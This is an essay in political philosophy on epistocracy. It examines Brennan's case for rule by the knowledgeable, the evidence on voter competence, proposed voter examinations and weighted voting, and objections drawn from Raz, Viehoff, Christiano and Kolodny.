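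Brennan acknowledges this gap. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King*, a blog post containing part of a draft of the book, he writes that his tenet "leaves open what, if anything, justifies political power". Democrats must answer that question too, but their answer may not be available to him. If the nine villagers had authority because all of them took part, it cannot pass to the three. If they had authority because their decisions tended to be good, it can pass to the three only if they decide at least as well, and then their competence is part of what entitles them to rule. This argument avoids the fallacy Estlund described because it no longer treats knowledge as sufficient. However, the anti-authority tenet cannot support an epistocracy without a further claim about who governs well.

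In 2011 Brennan defended a voter examination by comparing injustices. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that an examination would fail Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement. But a voting age fails it too, since a reasonable person could object to any particular cutoff. Most people regard the exclusion of a bright seventeen-year-old as a small injustice. Brennan thinks an examination would be about as unjust as that, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as a policy of enforcing verdicts that the court knows to be incompetent. An examination would also allow the state to abolish the voting age and enfranchise anyone who passed, even a three-year-old.

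Munn replies that no country has strictly universal suffrage, since every democracy already excludes children and usually some adults. Brennan can avoid this objection by referring to the present electorate instead, but his argument then depends on whether real voters resemble his bad juries. Excluding children also differs from excluding adults who fail the examination, because nearly every child will reach eighteen without doing anything, while some adults would study for the examination and fail it all their lives.

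The book puts more weight on results. In *Against Democracy*, an essay in The National Interest drawn from the book, Brennan compares governments to hammers, which people should judge by how well they work. He claims that people should adopt epistocracy if it works better than democracy, that there are good grounds to presume that some feasible version would, and that either system is acceptable if they perform equally well. He doesn't claim to have proved that epistocracy works better. His claims are more cautious than the book's title, and they make much of the dispute empirical.

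### What voters know

*Against Democracy* cites surveys about the 2000 presidential election between Al Gore and George W. Bush. Slightly more than half of Americans knew that Gore was the more liberal candidate, and 57 percent knew that he favoured higher spending. Significantly fewer than half knew that he was more supportive of abortion rights or of environmental regulation. People guessing between the two candidates would have been right about half the time.

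Political ignorance matters only if it changes how people vote. To test its effect, the political scientist Scott Althaus estimated the preferences of an imaginary public with the same mix of age, race, income and other traits as the real one, but a perfect score on a test of political facts. Its preferences differed systematically from those of actual Americans. Brennan combines this with Caplan's finding that the public makes systematic mistakes about economics, and with work by Andrew Healy showing that voters punish sitting politicians for bad weather. If Caplan and Althaus are right, Brennan says, voters do worse than they would by choosing at random.

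Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, thinks the evidence is much less clear-cut. In a complicated world, people often do well by ignoring most information. A voter who cares mainly about abortion can learn the candidates' positions on it and vote accordingly, even if they can't answer any other question in the survey. Reiss cites a study of the five American presidential elections from 1972 to 1988, which found that about 75 percent of voters chose the candidate they would have chosen with full information. This is a better record than the surveys suggest, but about one voter in four still chose the wrong candidate by their own standards, which is more than enough to decide most elections. The study also measures whether people voted in line with their own values, so a well-informed racist could count as having voted correctly.

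Much of this evidence is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting*, which Brennan wrote, cites books from 1996, 2007 and 2013 for its claim that average political knowledge is extremely low. Both sides mostly accept that many voters know little, but they disagree about whether this makes those voters incompetent. Brennan doesn't say how much a voter must know, and thinks he can rely on uncontroversial platitudes about competence instead. Munn points out that democracies already have a legal standard, which is roughly that a person understands what voting is and can choose between options. Nearly every adult meets it, so Brennan must have a higher one in mind. He needs to show that people who fall below his standard expose others to an undue risk. Showing that they create some risk isn't enough, because every voter does.

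### Whether many weak judges make a good one

An electorate might judge well as a group even if most of its voters judge poorly on their own. This possibility threatens Brennan's argument, because he justifies the competence principle by the risk to the governed, which would be small under a reliable electorate.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows how quickly small individual advantages can add up. Suppose 1,001 voters choose independently between two options, and each has a 51 percent chance of being right. On average about 510 of them will be right, and a majority needs 501. The number who are right typically varies by about 16 between votes, so it often falls below 501, but the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. With 10,001 such voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each voter has only a 49 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 26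 percent of the time with 1,001 voters and only about 2 percent with 10,001.

So the theorem can count for or against democracy, depending on whether voters are more or less than 50 percent likely to be right. If Brennan is right that they do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. But a bias about one policy doesn't show that voters do worse than chance in elections. A voter with mistaken views about tariffs may still have a better than even chance of picking the better of two parties, particularly if both parties favour the same tariffs. Adding voters also doesn't help if all 1,001 of them copy the same newspaper, since the majority is then right only as often as the newspaper is.

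Another argument, which its supporters call the *miracle of aggregation*, holds that an electorate can choose well even if the average voter knows nothing. Suppose that 20,000 of a million voters know which candidate is better and the rest in effect toss coins. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, at around 490,000 each way, so the informed voters give the better candidate a comfortable win. But if the uninformed lean towards the worse candidate by just 52 percent to 48, that candidate gets 509,600 votes and wins by about 19,000. Althaus's result damages this argument because it suggests that uninformed voters do lean in particular directions. Brennan adds that most democratic theorists no longer think such models describe real democracies.

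#### Diversity against ability

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends rule by the many on different grounds. She argues that a large, varied group will often make better decisions than a small group of able people, because its members see a problem in different ways. She bases this claim partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004.

The theorem is easiest to picture as a search for the highest point in a foggy landscape. Each searcher follows a method and stops when that method finds no higher ground. No method always reaches the summit, but wherever one searcher gets stuck below it, someone else in the population has a method that can go higher. If the pool of searchers is large enough, the best will use nearly identical methods and get stuck in the same places. A big enough group chosen at random will include, for each of those places, someone who can go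 higher, so it does better than the group of the best.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem does not support this interpretation, and the comparison does look skewed in favour of the varied team. The other team is in effect a single searcher repeated many times, while the varied team has every method needed to find the best solution. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a choice between a varied public and a moderately varied group of better-informed people. It also assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution once someone finds it, but in politics people often disagree about which solutions are better.

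Even if the theorem applied, it might not justify giving everyone a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may show only that a large restricted electorate is better than a tiny one. Landemore's argument has more force against some voter examinations than others. An examination that excluded a random tenth of the public would leave plenty of diversity, but one that mainly excluded the poor would remove a particular kind of experience.

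Brennan also replied to Landemore that an ideal epistocracy would know when ordinary people decide better and defer to them, just as an ideal democracy would know when to defer to experts, so the two would perform equally well under ideal conditions. Kling, an economist who had made a similar point, thinks the issue depends on which side is more overconfident. That seems a fair summary of the practical problem, since those in power would have to recognise the limits of their own judgement.

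### The systems on offer

Brennan wants to keep elections, parliaments and constitutional limits but change how much say each person has. None of his proposals involves a philosopher king. He agrees with Aristotle that no suitable candidates exist, and he expects that an office with that much power would attract people who would abuse it.

The simplest change is a *voter examination*. Brennan has suggested borrowing questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, or from the citizenship test for immigrants. A stricter version would require a score of three or higher on the Advanced Placement examinations in economics and political science, which American students take at secondary school. He would like one state to try an examination first, preferably a state with relatively little corruption, such as New Hampshire. Brennan also lists Mill's *plural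 voting*, under which citizens could earn extra votes by, for example, passing a test of basic knowledge.

Under an *epistocratic veto*, elections would stay the same and parliament would pass laws as it does now, but a council could strike those laws down. The council could not make laws or appoint anyone, and any citizen who passed a competency test could join. Caplan has proposed giving the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, a veto of this kind over uneconomical legislation. Blocking a new law keeps the old one in force, so a council that vetoed the repeal of a bad tax would in practice be making people pay it.

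The philosopher Claudio López-Guerra has proposed an *enfranchisement lottery*. Nobody would have the vote by default. Shortly before an election, the state would draw a random sample of citizens, who could earn the right to vote by studying the candidates and discussing them in small groups. Candidates would campaign without knowing who the voters would be. Because everyone has the same chance of selection, the scheme largely avoids the worry that a test would favour rich or well-educated people. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends it against democrats who think only universal suffrage is justified, and against epistocrats who doubt that it would produce competent voters. The scheme also comes closest to a jury, because it chooses ordinary people and then prepares them for a particular decision.

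#### Correcting the votes

Brennan's preferred system, according to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Schleisser contra Brennan on Epistocracy, Sort Of*, lets everyone vote but weights the votes by knowledge, with a correction for demographic differences. He has called one version of this *government by simulated oracle*. In a later chapter he describes *enlightened preference voting*, which estimates what the same public would have wanted if fully informed. Everyone would vote, take a short quiz and state their age, race, income and so on. Statisticians would work out how knowledge affects votes among otherwise similar people, and use the result to predict how everyone would have voted with a perfect score. Nintil's *In Defense of Brennanian Epistocracy* explains that a linear regression could do this.

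Consider a referendum on a tariff in a town where half the voters are poor and half are rich. The numbers here are invented.

| Group | Share who pass the quiz | Support among those who pass | Support among those who fail | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| Rich | 60% | 30% | 50% | 38% |

In an ordinary vote, the tariff passes with 51 percent. The corrected count treats everyone as if they held the views of the informed people in their own group, so support falls to 35 percent and the tariff fails. Letting only people who pass an examination vote would also defeat the tariff, but three quarters of those voters would be rich. The main attraction of the corrected count is that it restores the poor to half of the total.

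The method assumes that the poor people who failed the quiz would think like the poor people who passed if they learned more. This may be false, because the ones who passed may have had more schooling or steadier jobs, and their opinions about tariffs may come from that rather than from their knowledge. Statisticians can correct for schooling and jobs if they have measured them, but not for differences they haven't thought of. Brennan would publish the data so that anyone could check the calculation, but most citizens would still have to take it on trust that a proposal with 51 percent of the vote had lost.

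### Whether a test can find the competent

An examination can test whether people know which party controls the legislature, but it is much less clear that the results identify people who will vote well. Kogelmann observes that Brennan's definition of competence covers reasoning, current events and social science, and that a voter could be competent in all three and still vote for racial segregation. To exclude the immoral and corrupt electorates that Brennan describes, the definition would also have to require that voters know which policies are morally permissible and are motivated to act on that knowledge.

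No examination can measure motivation, because anyone can claim to care about justice. The state might look for an outward sign of it, such as volunteering, but if volunteering earned people the vote, those who wanted political power would start to volunteer, and volunteers would no longer be an unusually decent group. Brennan's best reply is that voters already mean well, since research finds that they vote for what they believe is the national interest rather than their own. Kogelmann went through the studies Brennan cites and found that several show something else. In one, racial intolerance and conservatism explained white opposition to busing (transporting children between districts to integrate schools) better than self-interest did. This doesn't show that these people were voting morally, even though they weren't voting selfishly.

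An epistocrat can accept this and still say that removing the ignorant from the electorate would be an improvement. Kogelmann answers by analogy that a car with two faults can be more dangerous than one with five if its two faults occur often enough. Knowledgeable voters tend to be strongly partisan, and a smaller, less varied electorate might find it easier to exploit everyone else. He claims only that there isn't enough evidence to rule this out.

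#### Who would fail

On American surveys of basic political knowledge, white people score higher on average than black people, men higher than women, and the rich higher than the poor. Brennan says in the book that if the United States adopted an examination of his own design, he would expect those who passed to be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed and male. He denies that this would make the examination unjust. He argues that if poverty keeps members of some groups out of medical school, the poverty is unjust, not the rule that surgeons need medical degrees.

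The comparison overlooks that people without a medical degree can still get surgery, while people without a vote have less power to get the government to address their poverty. Kogelmann notes that 70.9 percent of eligible white Americans voted in 2020, compared with 58.4 percent of eligible non-white Americans. Politicians may already neglect groups that vote less, but they have to consider that those groups could turn out next time. They would not have that reason to consider people who had lost the vote by failing an examination.

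People affected by a policy may also know things about it that no examination covers. A woman whom the police stop every week knows something about policing that most senators don't, even if she doesn't know who sits in the Senate. This argument requires only that such people have evidence others lack. It doesn't depend on the claim Estlund declined to make, that victims know best what justice requires. The philosopher María Pía Méndez similarly argues that a uniform group of well-informed voters might choose sensible policies without knowing how the rest of the public would prefer the government to carry them out.

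Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, replies that this loss might be smaller than the gain from better-informed voting, and that its size depends on the system. Plural voting excludes nobody, the lottery draws on the whole population, and an easy examination would let more people through. These are good replies on behalf of the milder schemes. An epistocracy could also ask the people it excludes what they know, since people can be consulted without having a vote. But according to *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, officially labelling people incompetent would devalue them in public discussion, and others might then stop listening to the people they had promised to consult.

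#### Experts who disagree

Reiss objects to a test on different grounds, denying that superior political judgement exists. Pilots and passengers agree that the plane should arrive safely, and pilots know how to make that happen. In politics, people want many conflicting things, and nobody understands very well how to get any of them. Brennan cites free trade as something economists agree on. Reiss answers that at best mainstream economists agree on it, and points to the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang, who argues that nearly all of today's rich countries grew rich through protection and subsidies. Even if free trade increases total wealth, as it does in David Ricardo's model of English cloth and Portuguese wine, it puts English winemakers out of work, and economics cannot settle whether the extra wealth is worth the lost jobs.

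Reiss also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent twenty years collecting roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually did worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. Brennan objects that Tetlock's "laypeople" were students at Berkeley, one of America's most selective universities, and that Tetlock asked questions that experts themselves consider hard. Reiss replies that the first objection supports his own argument, because comparing experts with clever students shows what specialist knowledge adds to general ability, and it seems to have added very little.

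Brennan's second objection is better, since experts may be reliable about easy questions even if they can't predict the next revolution. Reiss's general conclusion also goes too far. He allows that an expert might understand the trade-off between freedom and equality better than other people, and someone who understands a choice better has at least one advantage in making it. But his argument creates a dilemma for whoever writes the examination. Brennan suggests that it might stick to basic facts and "largely uncontested social scientific claims". The more closely it does so, the less it measures the economic understanding that was supposed to make voters competent. A harder examination would measure more of that understanding, but it would also exclude some people for belonging to a school of economics that the examiners reject.

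### Who would write it

Any government that runs a voter examination has a reason to write questions that its opponents will fail. Brennan acknowledges this danger, but hopes that citizens would watch the examiners closely, because people become incensed at any attempt to take votes away. He also admits that the countries most in need of a good examination are the least likely to run one well, and says he would trust Denmark with the job more than Italy.

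In The National Interest, Brennan suggests letting the whole public vote on what the test should contain. He argues that voters know what a competent person is like even though they are bad at picking one, so the proposal is less circular than it sounds. They can also say what counts as political competence without the social science they would need to judge a trade policy. The proposal is ingenious because the restricted electorate would owe its power to a democratic decision. But each party would campaign for the test that suited its own supporters, and Brennan offers little reason to think that voters would judge those campaigns better than any others. If the first vote produced a bad test, the people it excluded could not vote to change it unless the whole public kept the right to vote on the test again.

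Brennan's general reply is that special interests corrupt democracies too, so the only question is which system does better in practice. Landemore calls abuse "probably the most straightforward argument against epistocracies", and Gibbons, who is sympathetic to epistocracy, considers it a tremendously difficult problem that supporters of epistocracy cannot reasonably ignore. Epistocracy seems more exposed to abuse than democracy. A democratic government that rigs the rules still has to face the people it has cheated at the next election, while an epistocratic government could rig the examination so that many of them fail. The lottery reduces this risk because officials don't choose who is eligible, although they could still slant the training. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) argues that Brennan's position is ironic because we may lack the knowledge needed to make rule by the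 knowledgeable work well.

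## Raz's test of when obedience is justified

Even an examination that identified the competent perfectly would not explain why anyone should obey them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the strongest argument that knowledge can confer authority. He thinks one person can have authority over others when obeying her helps them do what they already ought to do. On this view, experts need not deserve power. Viehoff considers the rival idea that people owe experts obedience as a form of respect, and points out that they could just as well show respect by listening carefully to experts or giving them trophies.

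One of Viehoff's examples shows the appeal of Raz's idea. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself but can tell another passenger how to do it. This second passenger has a duty to try to save the man, and she can best do that by following the doctor's orders. So she ought to do what he tells her because he tells her to. Estlund derived his flight attendant's authority from consent that it would be wrong to refuse, but this argument doesn't rely on consent.

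In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had argued in 1970 that nobody could. He thought that each person has a duty to always act on their own moral judgement, and that obeying means doing something because someone else said so. But promises also commit people to setting aside their own judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) notes that an anarchist needs promises to replace the state's orders. Raz replies that people who insist on their own judgement sometimes act worse as a result. If the passenger rejects the doctor's instructions and follows her own theory of resuscitation, she keeps her independence, but the man may die.

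### What the test requires

Raz's central claim is the *normal justification thesis*. The normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him if he treats A's directives as binding than if he tries to follow those reasons directly. These reasons are considerations that count for or against an action, whether or not B recognises them, and they include his duties to others. A selfish man may therefore be bound to obey a tax office that makes him pay his fair share, even though he would rather keep the money.

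Raz's companion claim, the *dependence thesis*, is that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Citizens already have reason to contribute to the common good, and a tax law can help them do so by setting out an efficient and fair way to share the cost. If a king taxes them to build himself a palace, his directive doesn't rest on any reason they already had.

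Raz also holds that a directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons, which he calls *pre-emption*. Suppose the passenger would choose correctly between two techniques 70 percent of the time, and the doctor 90 percent of the time. If she follows his orders only when she agrees with them, she always does what she would have done anyway, and is still right 70 percent of the time. To benefit from his knowledge, she has to follow his orders even when she disagrees.

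Some critics think it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. The doctor might tell her to give the patient a drink from a bottle that she can see contains bleach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz mainly responds that people should watch for clear cases for overriding a rule and otherwise follow it without reopening the question. This seems right, because spotting bleach takes much less skill than judging resuscitation techniques. Pre-emption can also be limited in scope. A manager's order may exclude an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the fact that the assigned task is dangerous.

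#### Matters people should decide for themselves

Raz adds an *independence condition*, which exempts matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but he should still choose his own. The same may be true of a present for one's mother. Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) traces the condition to Raz's view that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives through their projects and relationships. Someone who takes up the cello acquires a reason to practise that no expert could have discovered beforehand.

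Raz's independence condition protects private life better than it protects a say in government. Taxes and wars affect everyone, so a voter can't claim the right to make his own mistakes about them as he can about his friendships. An epistocrat could accept the condition and still argue that, in preventing famine, deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself. An opponent would have to show either that deciding for oneself is similarly important in politics and private life, or that the experts fail the normal justification thesis.

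### Why the test doesn't produce a ruler

The thesis compares how well a particular person does with and without a particular authority, so authority of this kind is *piecemeal*, meaning that it can vary by person and by subject. Suppose a government agency sets safe doses for medicines. Most people will do better by following its rules than by choosing doses themselves, but a pharmacologist who knows more than the agency's staff may not. She may still be a poor judge of her fair share of taxes, and so be bound by the tax law. Her accountant might be bound by the rules on medicines but not by some of the tax rules.

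States claim much more than this. Viehoff quotes the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who says that they claim to regulate "the vital interests of everyone within their territory". Raz doubts that the state has authority over all its subjects on every matter it might address. An epistocrat could reply that people who exempt themselves from the rules often overestimate their own ability. That is a good reason for officials to be wary of granting exemptions, but it doesn't give the pharmacologist who really does know better a duty to obey. The thesis is also only about duties, so even where experts pass the test, they need a further argument to show that they may use force.

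*Coordination* gives states a claim to authority over more people. Drivers have a strong reason to keep to the same side of the road but no particular reason to prefer either side, so a law that picks one helps all of them, including the pharmacologist. Raz considers the ability to secure coordination a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, and perhaps the main one. But the legislator who picks a side only needs drivers to follow her, and she can do this without knowing anything they don't. Coordination therefore supports authority over nearly everyone but gives epistocracy less help than any other part of Raz's account.

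### Finding the expert

Viehoff argues that even an expert will usually lack political authority, because obeying her helps only people who can tell that she is the one to obey. An expert's authority is *compensatory*, meaning that it makes up for the subject's own unreliability. To benefit, the subject must identify the expert and work out what her directives require of him. If he finds this as hard as judging the matter himself, obedience brings no gain and the justification fails, which Viehoff calls the *non-compensation argument*. He treats obedience as a means, and whether a means is worth using depends on the user's abilities, just as cycling to school makes sense only for someone who can ride a bicycle. He isn't claiming that people have only the reasons they can recognise.

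A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. You face repeated choices between two options and are right 70 percent of the time. A true expert is right 90 percent of the time and a false expert 55 percent. If *p* is the chance that the person you pick is a true expert, then by obeying whomever you pick you will be right with probability

0.90*p* + 0.55(1 − *p*) = 0.55 + 0.35*p*.

This is greater than 0.70 only if *p* is greater than 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or about 43 percent. The required figure falls as the true expert becomes more accurate:

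| True expert's accuracy | How often you must pick a true expert |
|---|---|
| 75% | more than 75% |
| 80% | more than 60% |
| 90% | more than 43% |
| 95% | more than 37.5% |
| 100% | more than 33% |

Greater expertise helps a lot at first, then less and less. Even if the true expert, human or machine, is infallible, you will be right less often by obeying than by using your own judgement unless you pick that expert at least a third of the time, because the false experts are less reliable than you are. Picking the true expert that often may be difficult. If only one in ten people who claim to be experts is a true expert, and true experts are right 90 percent of the time, obeying a claimant at random makes you right 58.5 percent of the time. If the false experts are right only 30 percent of the time, you must pick the 90 percent expert more than two thirds of the time to do better than your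 own judgement.

Whether you should obey an expert also depends on how reliable you are. Someone who is right only half the time gains by obeying even an expert who is right 55 percent of the time, while someone who is right 92 percent of the time loses by obeying an expert who is right 90 percent. This is why Raz's test is piecemeal, and the same expert can have authority over some people but not others. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but Viehoff notes that the size of an expert's mistakes also matters.

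Misunderstanding the expert can also erase the gain from obedience. Suppose you pick a true expert 60 percent of the time, so the directives you receive are right 76 percent of the time. If you misread one in ten of them and do the opposite, you will be right 70.8 percent of the time, which is barely better than obeying no one.

Viehoff says that the subject must be more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the matter itself, and usually quite a bit more. This is too strict as a comparison of percentages. In the first example, you are right about the matter 70 percent of the time but need to pick a true expert only 43 percent of the time, because even false experts are often right. If false experts were always wrong, his claim would hold, and you would have to pick the 90 percent expert about 78 percent of the time. His underlying argument doesn't depend on this claim, because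 it requires only that obedience make people more reliable overall.

#### Why moral experts are hard to agree on

People can often recognise skills in others that they lack themselves. Someone who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and two people who disagree about medicine can both see that one doctor has more success than her colleagues. Viehoff thinks moral expertise is different, because checking whether someone's moral judgements have been correct requires the same ability as making those judgements oneself.

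People can still recognise moral expertise. A man might notice that when he and his sister disagree, he usually comes to share her view after thinking it over. He then has a reason to defer to her when he must decide quickly. But his neighbour, whose considered views are different, may find by the same test that he has reason to defer to a priest. Each has found someone worth obeying, but neither the sister nor the priest has authority over the whole town, because that would require most citizens to be bound to obey the same person. Viehoff calls this requirement the *convergence condition*.

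Citizens might instead judge candidates by how they think. They can often agree that somebody is unbiased and reflective, but many people are, so these qualities don't single out a ruler. Unusual moral insight might, but citizens would have to rely on their own moral views to recognise it, and would disagree again.

An epistocrat could try to avoid the problem by claiming authority only over technical matters. If citizens already have a duty to limit the spread of a disease, and following the chief scientist is the best way to do it, Viehoff allows that she may have authority over them. But governments usually go further. They tell parents to send their children to school, without adding "if you have reason to give them a decent start in life". Justifying an unconditional order like that requires weighing everything at stake, which takes moral as well as technical judgement.

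People can also benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that she is one, as young children do when they obey their parents just for being their parents. A society might similarly teach everyone to obey the graduates of a certain academy without saying why. Viehoff doubts that this would keep working. The graduates' power would attract people who wanted the degree but not the knowledge, and citizens who didn't know that the degree was supposed to show knowledge couldn't tell when it no longer did. There is also normally nobody to step in when rulers fail their subjects, as the state can when parents fail their children.

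Viehoff admits that his argument depends on these conjectures about politics. The argument would be weaker in a society whose members largely agreed about morality. But he avoids the dispute over whose objections are qualified, because his argument concerns what actual people can identify.

Raz came close to accepting the same requirement. Kirby quotes him writing in 2006 that authorities must be knowable to their subjects, since people can't reliably follow an authority they can't identify. This is hard to reconcile with Raz's other work, which upholds a government's authority over Nazis and religious extremists who reject it. Raz answers that people of normal capacities can "in principle" understand a sound justification. Kirby imagines that the libertarian Robert Nozick had been right about politics and that John Rawls, after a long inquiry, still couldn't believe it. If Rawls must obey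 anyway, his obedience no longer rests on his own judgement, and Raz had relied on that basis to reconcile authority with self-reliance.

### Whether helping people gives a right to command them

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that even if people could easily find the right expert, she might have no authority over them. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, examines Darwall's example of a man saving for retirement, who would do better to follow a financial expert's directives than to choose his own investments. The normal justification thesis seems to give her authority over him. But if he ignores her, he may be foolish without wronging her, and she has no standing to demand that he comply. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall says that the benefit of treating someone as an authority is a reason of the wrong kind for thinking that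 she is one. Similarly, the fact that a belief might make a person happier is no evidence that it is true.

Raz replied in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010). He argues that a person can have the power to impose duties that are not owed to her, so the man's lack of accountability to the expert does not show that she lacks authority over him. Raz agrees that she has no practical authority, but denies that she satisfies his thesis. Once she has told the man which fund is best and he believes her, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so he would gain nothing more by obeying her.

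This is a good reply to Darwall, but it weakens the case for epistocracy. Raz concludes that the thesis isn't met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view. If so, expertise alone supports a claim to be believed, not a right to command. Even the doctor on the plane may only be giving urgent advice. When he says to press harder, the passenger learns that she should. His orders go beyond advice if several people are helping and he decides who does compressions and who fetches equipment, because until he speaks none of them has a reason to do one job rather than the other. Obedience might also help someone who believes an expert but is too weak-willed to act on the belief, though that is a narrow basis for a government.

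A case that the political philosopher Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams is harder for Raz. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint, which would slow production. He resists the Nazis better by following their orders ineptly than he would by refusing. The thesis then implies that they have authority over him, which is absurd. Some of Raz's defenders add that an authority must be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power. That gives the right answer about George, but it means accepting that improving someone's conduct isn't enough for authority. *The Role of Authority* reaches a similar conclusion about chefs, teachers and parents, whose authority depends on whether the practices that give them their roles are justified.

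Expertise can still matter in choosing who holds an office that has authority for some other reason. If everyone already looks to a harbour master to direct the ships, they are better off with a competent one, even if the captains can't tell how competent she is. Only the people who appoint her need to judge her competence. Viehoff accepts this, but he denies that the best candidate has a right to the job, since a prize would recognise her ability just as well. He also warns that people who write constitutions should be less confident than voters about which abilities to select for, because the problems an office faces may change over the decades.

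Brennan could use this argument to defend a more competent electorate without claiming that anyone must obey voters because of what those voters know. But he would have to show that the government would still have authority after the change. Viehoff thinks this authority rests partly on citizens making decisions as equals. If he is right, an epistocracy could improve the government's decisions while weakening the duty to obey them.

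## Why equality and freedom count against even a good ruler

If a government's authority depends partly on equality, as Viehoff thinks, even a perfectly chosen expert might lack a right to rule. Imagine an island ruled by such an expert, called the Regent. She is wise and kind, everyone knows it, and she alone makes the laws and sets the taxes. Each islander, after enough reflection, would endorse every decision she makes, but nobody can overrule or remove her. Neither Estlund's appeal to reasonable doubt nor Viehoff's problem of finding the expert applies here. Some philosophers still object that the arrangement denies the islanders equality, and others that it leaves them unfree.

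### Equality that people can see

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starts from the principle that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this requires, and their limited experience biases their judgement. Even perfectly equal laws would therefore look unequal to many people living under them. Christiano concludes that a society must treat people as equals in a way they can all see, which he calls *public equality*.

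Christiano holds that giving people an equal say is itself a way of treating them as equals, whatever it leads to. If a farmer and a nurse disagree about a grain tax, both can see that each of them had one vote, even though they can't settle whether the tax treats them equally by reading the law. Public equality also requires liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum of economic resources.

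This rules out giving some people a larger say than others when all have roughly equal stakes in the outcome. It also limits what a majority may do. If a legislature democratically decided to bar one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, Christiano thinks the decision would have no authority and a court could be right to overturn it. He compares the value of democracy to that of pleasure, which is usually good for its own sake, though one might think that a sadist's pleasure has no value.

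Judges may strike down laws that violate public equality, provided they do so reliably and leave other laws alone. Christiano isn't sure that American judges meet this standard. He also thinks that even when a court rules correctly, it would have been better for the legislature to make the just decision itself.

The argument from equality is harder to apply to elected officials. Christiano holds that a democratic assembly gives everyone an equal say, but its members have far more power than the people who elect them. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives people good reason to prefer elections to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that equality is hard to reconcile with officials who rule largely as they see fit between elections.

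The Regent violates public equality. A fisherman who thinks her harbour tax is unfair would change his mind if he reflected long enough, but he hasn't, and all he can see is that her judgement counted and his didn't. The objection would be weaker if the islanders had actually reflected and now agreed with her about everything. Christiano's argument begins with disagreement, and if everyone agrees, it is less clear why people need a vote to see that the laws treat them as equals.

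### Standing below another person

As Cox points out, Christiano derives social equality from equal consideration of people's interests, not from the value of relating to one another as equals. Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) deals more directly with how people stand towards one another. He argues that every person has a claim not to stand below another in a social hierarchy, with slavery and caste as the extreme cases. One person can stand below another because the other has power over them, has more power over third parties, or gets more respect for no good reason.

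Most inequalities of power are nothing like slavery. A driving examiner has power over a learner, but only for half an hour and over one matter, and the learner can come back another day and get a different examiner. Kolodny calls features like these *tempering factors*. Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, identifies another of his factors, that the two people are equals in some other recognised relationship.

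The state's power is permanent, wide-ranging and almost impossible to escape, so these factors don't help much. Kolodny doesn't think it helps that the state is an institution either, because without the robes and badges it is really "other people". He therefore looks for further conditions that would stop officials from being their subjects' superiors. Impersonal reasons must justify officials' power, which rules out using it for private advantage, and officials may have no more discretion than those reasons require. They must live under their own laws and answer to the public. Citizens must also have an equal opportunity to influence what officials do.

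#### Choosing one's superior

Kolodny once argued that voters delegate power to their representatives, much as a client delegates power to a lawyer without becoming the lawyer's inferior. Ingham (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, responds with the example of a slave whose late owner's will lets him choose his next master from a list of candidates. The slave and the master he chooses are still not equals. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, similarly observes that nobody would be the equal of an elected absolute monarch.

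In his book, Kolodny says that voters must be able to constrain or overrule officials and give them instructions that the officials follow, as well as choose among candidates. An election can supply these instructions if candidates run on clear platforms. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) allows representatives to try to change voters' minds, but says it is undemocratic for them to continue with a policy after they have demonstrably failed to persuade voters.

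These conditions exclude the elected monarch, but it is less clear that they permit independent judges and central bankers. Kolodny defends both, though Wilson observes that their independence seems to limit voters' power to instruct the government. *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People* goes further and describes elected politicians in general as the social superiors of their constituents.

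Judges are less of a problem for Ingham's own proposal. He thinks social equality requires people to have equal *arbitrary* power, meaning power to settle matters according to their personal preferences. A judge who must apply the law and give reasons may have a lot of power but very little of this kind. On the same account, Brennan's epistocracy fails even if the voters who pass the test are fair-minded, because equality depends on the power they hold, not on how they choose to use it.

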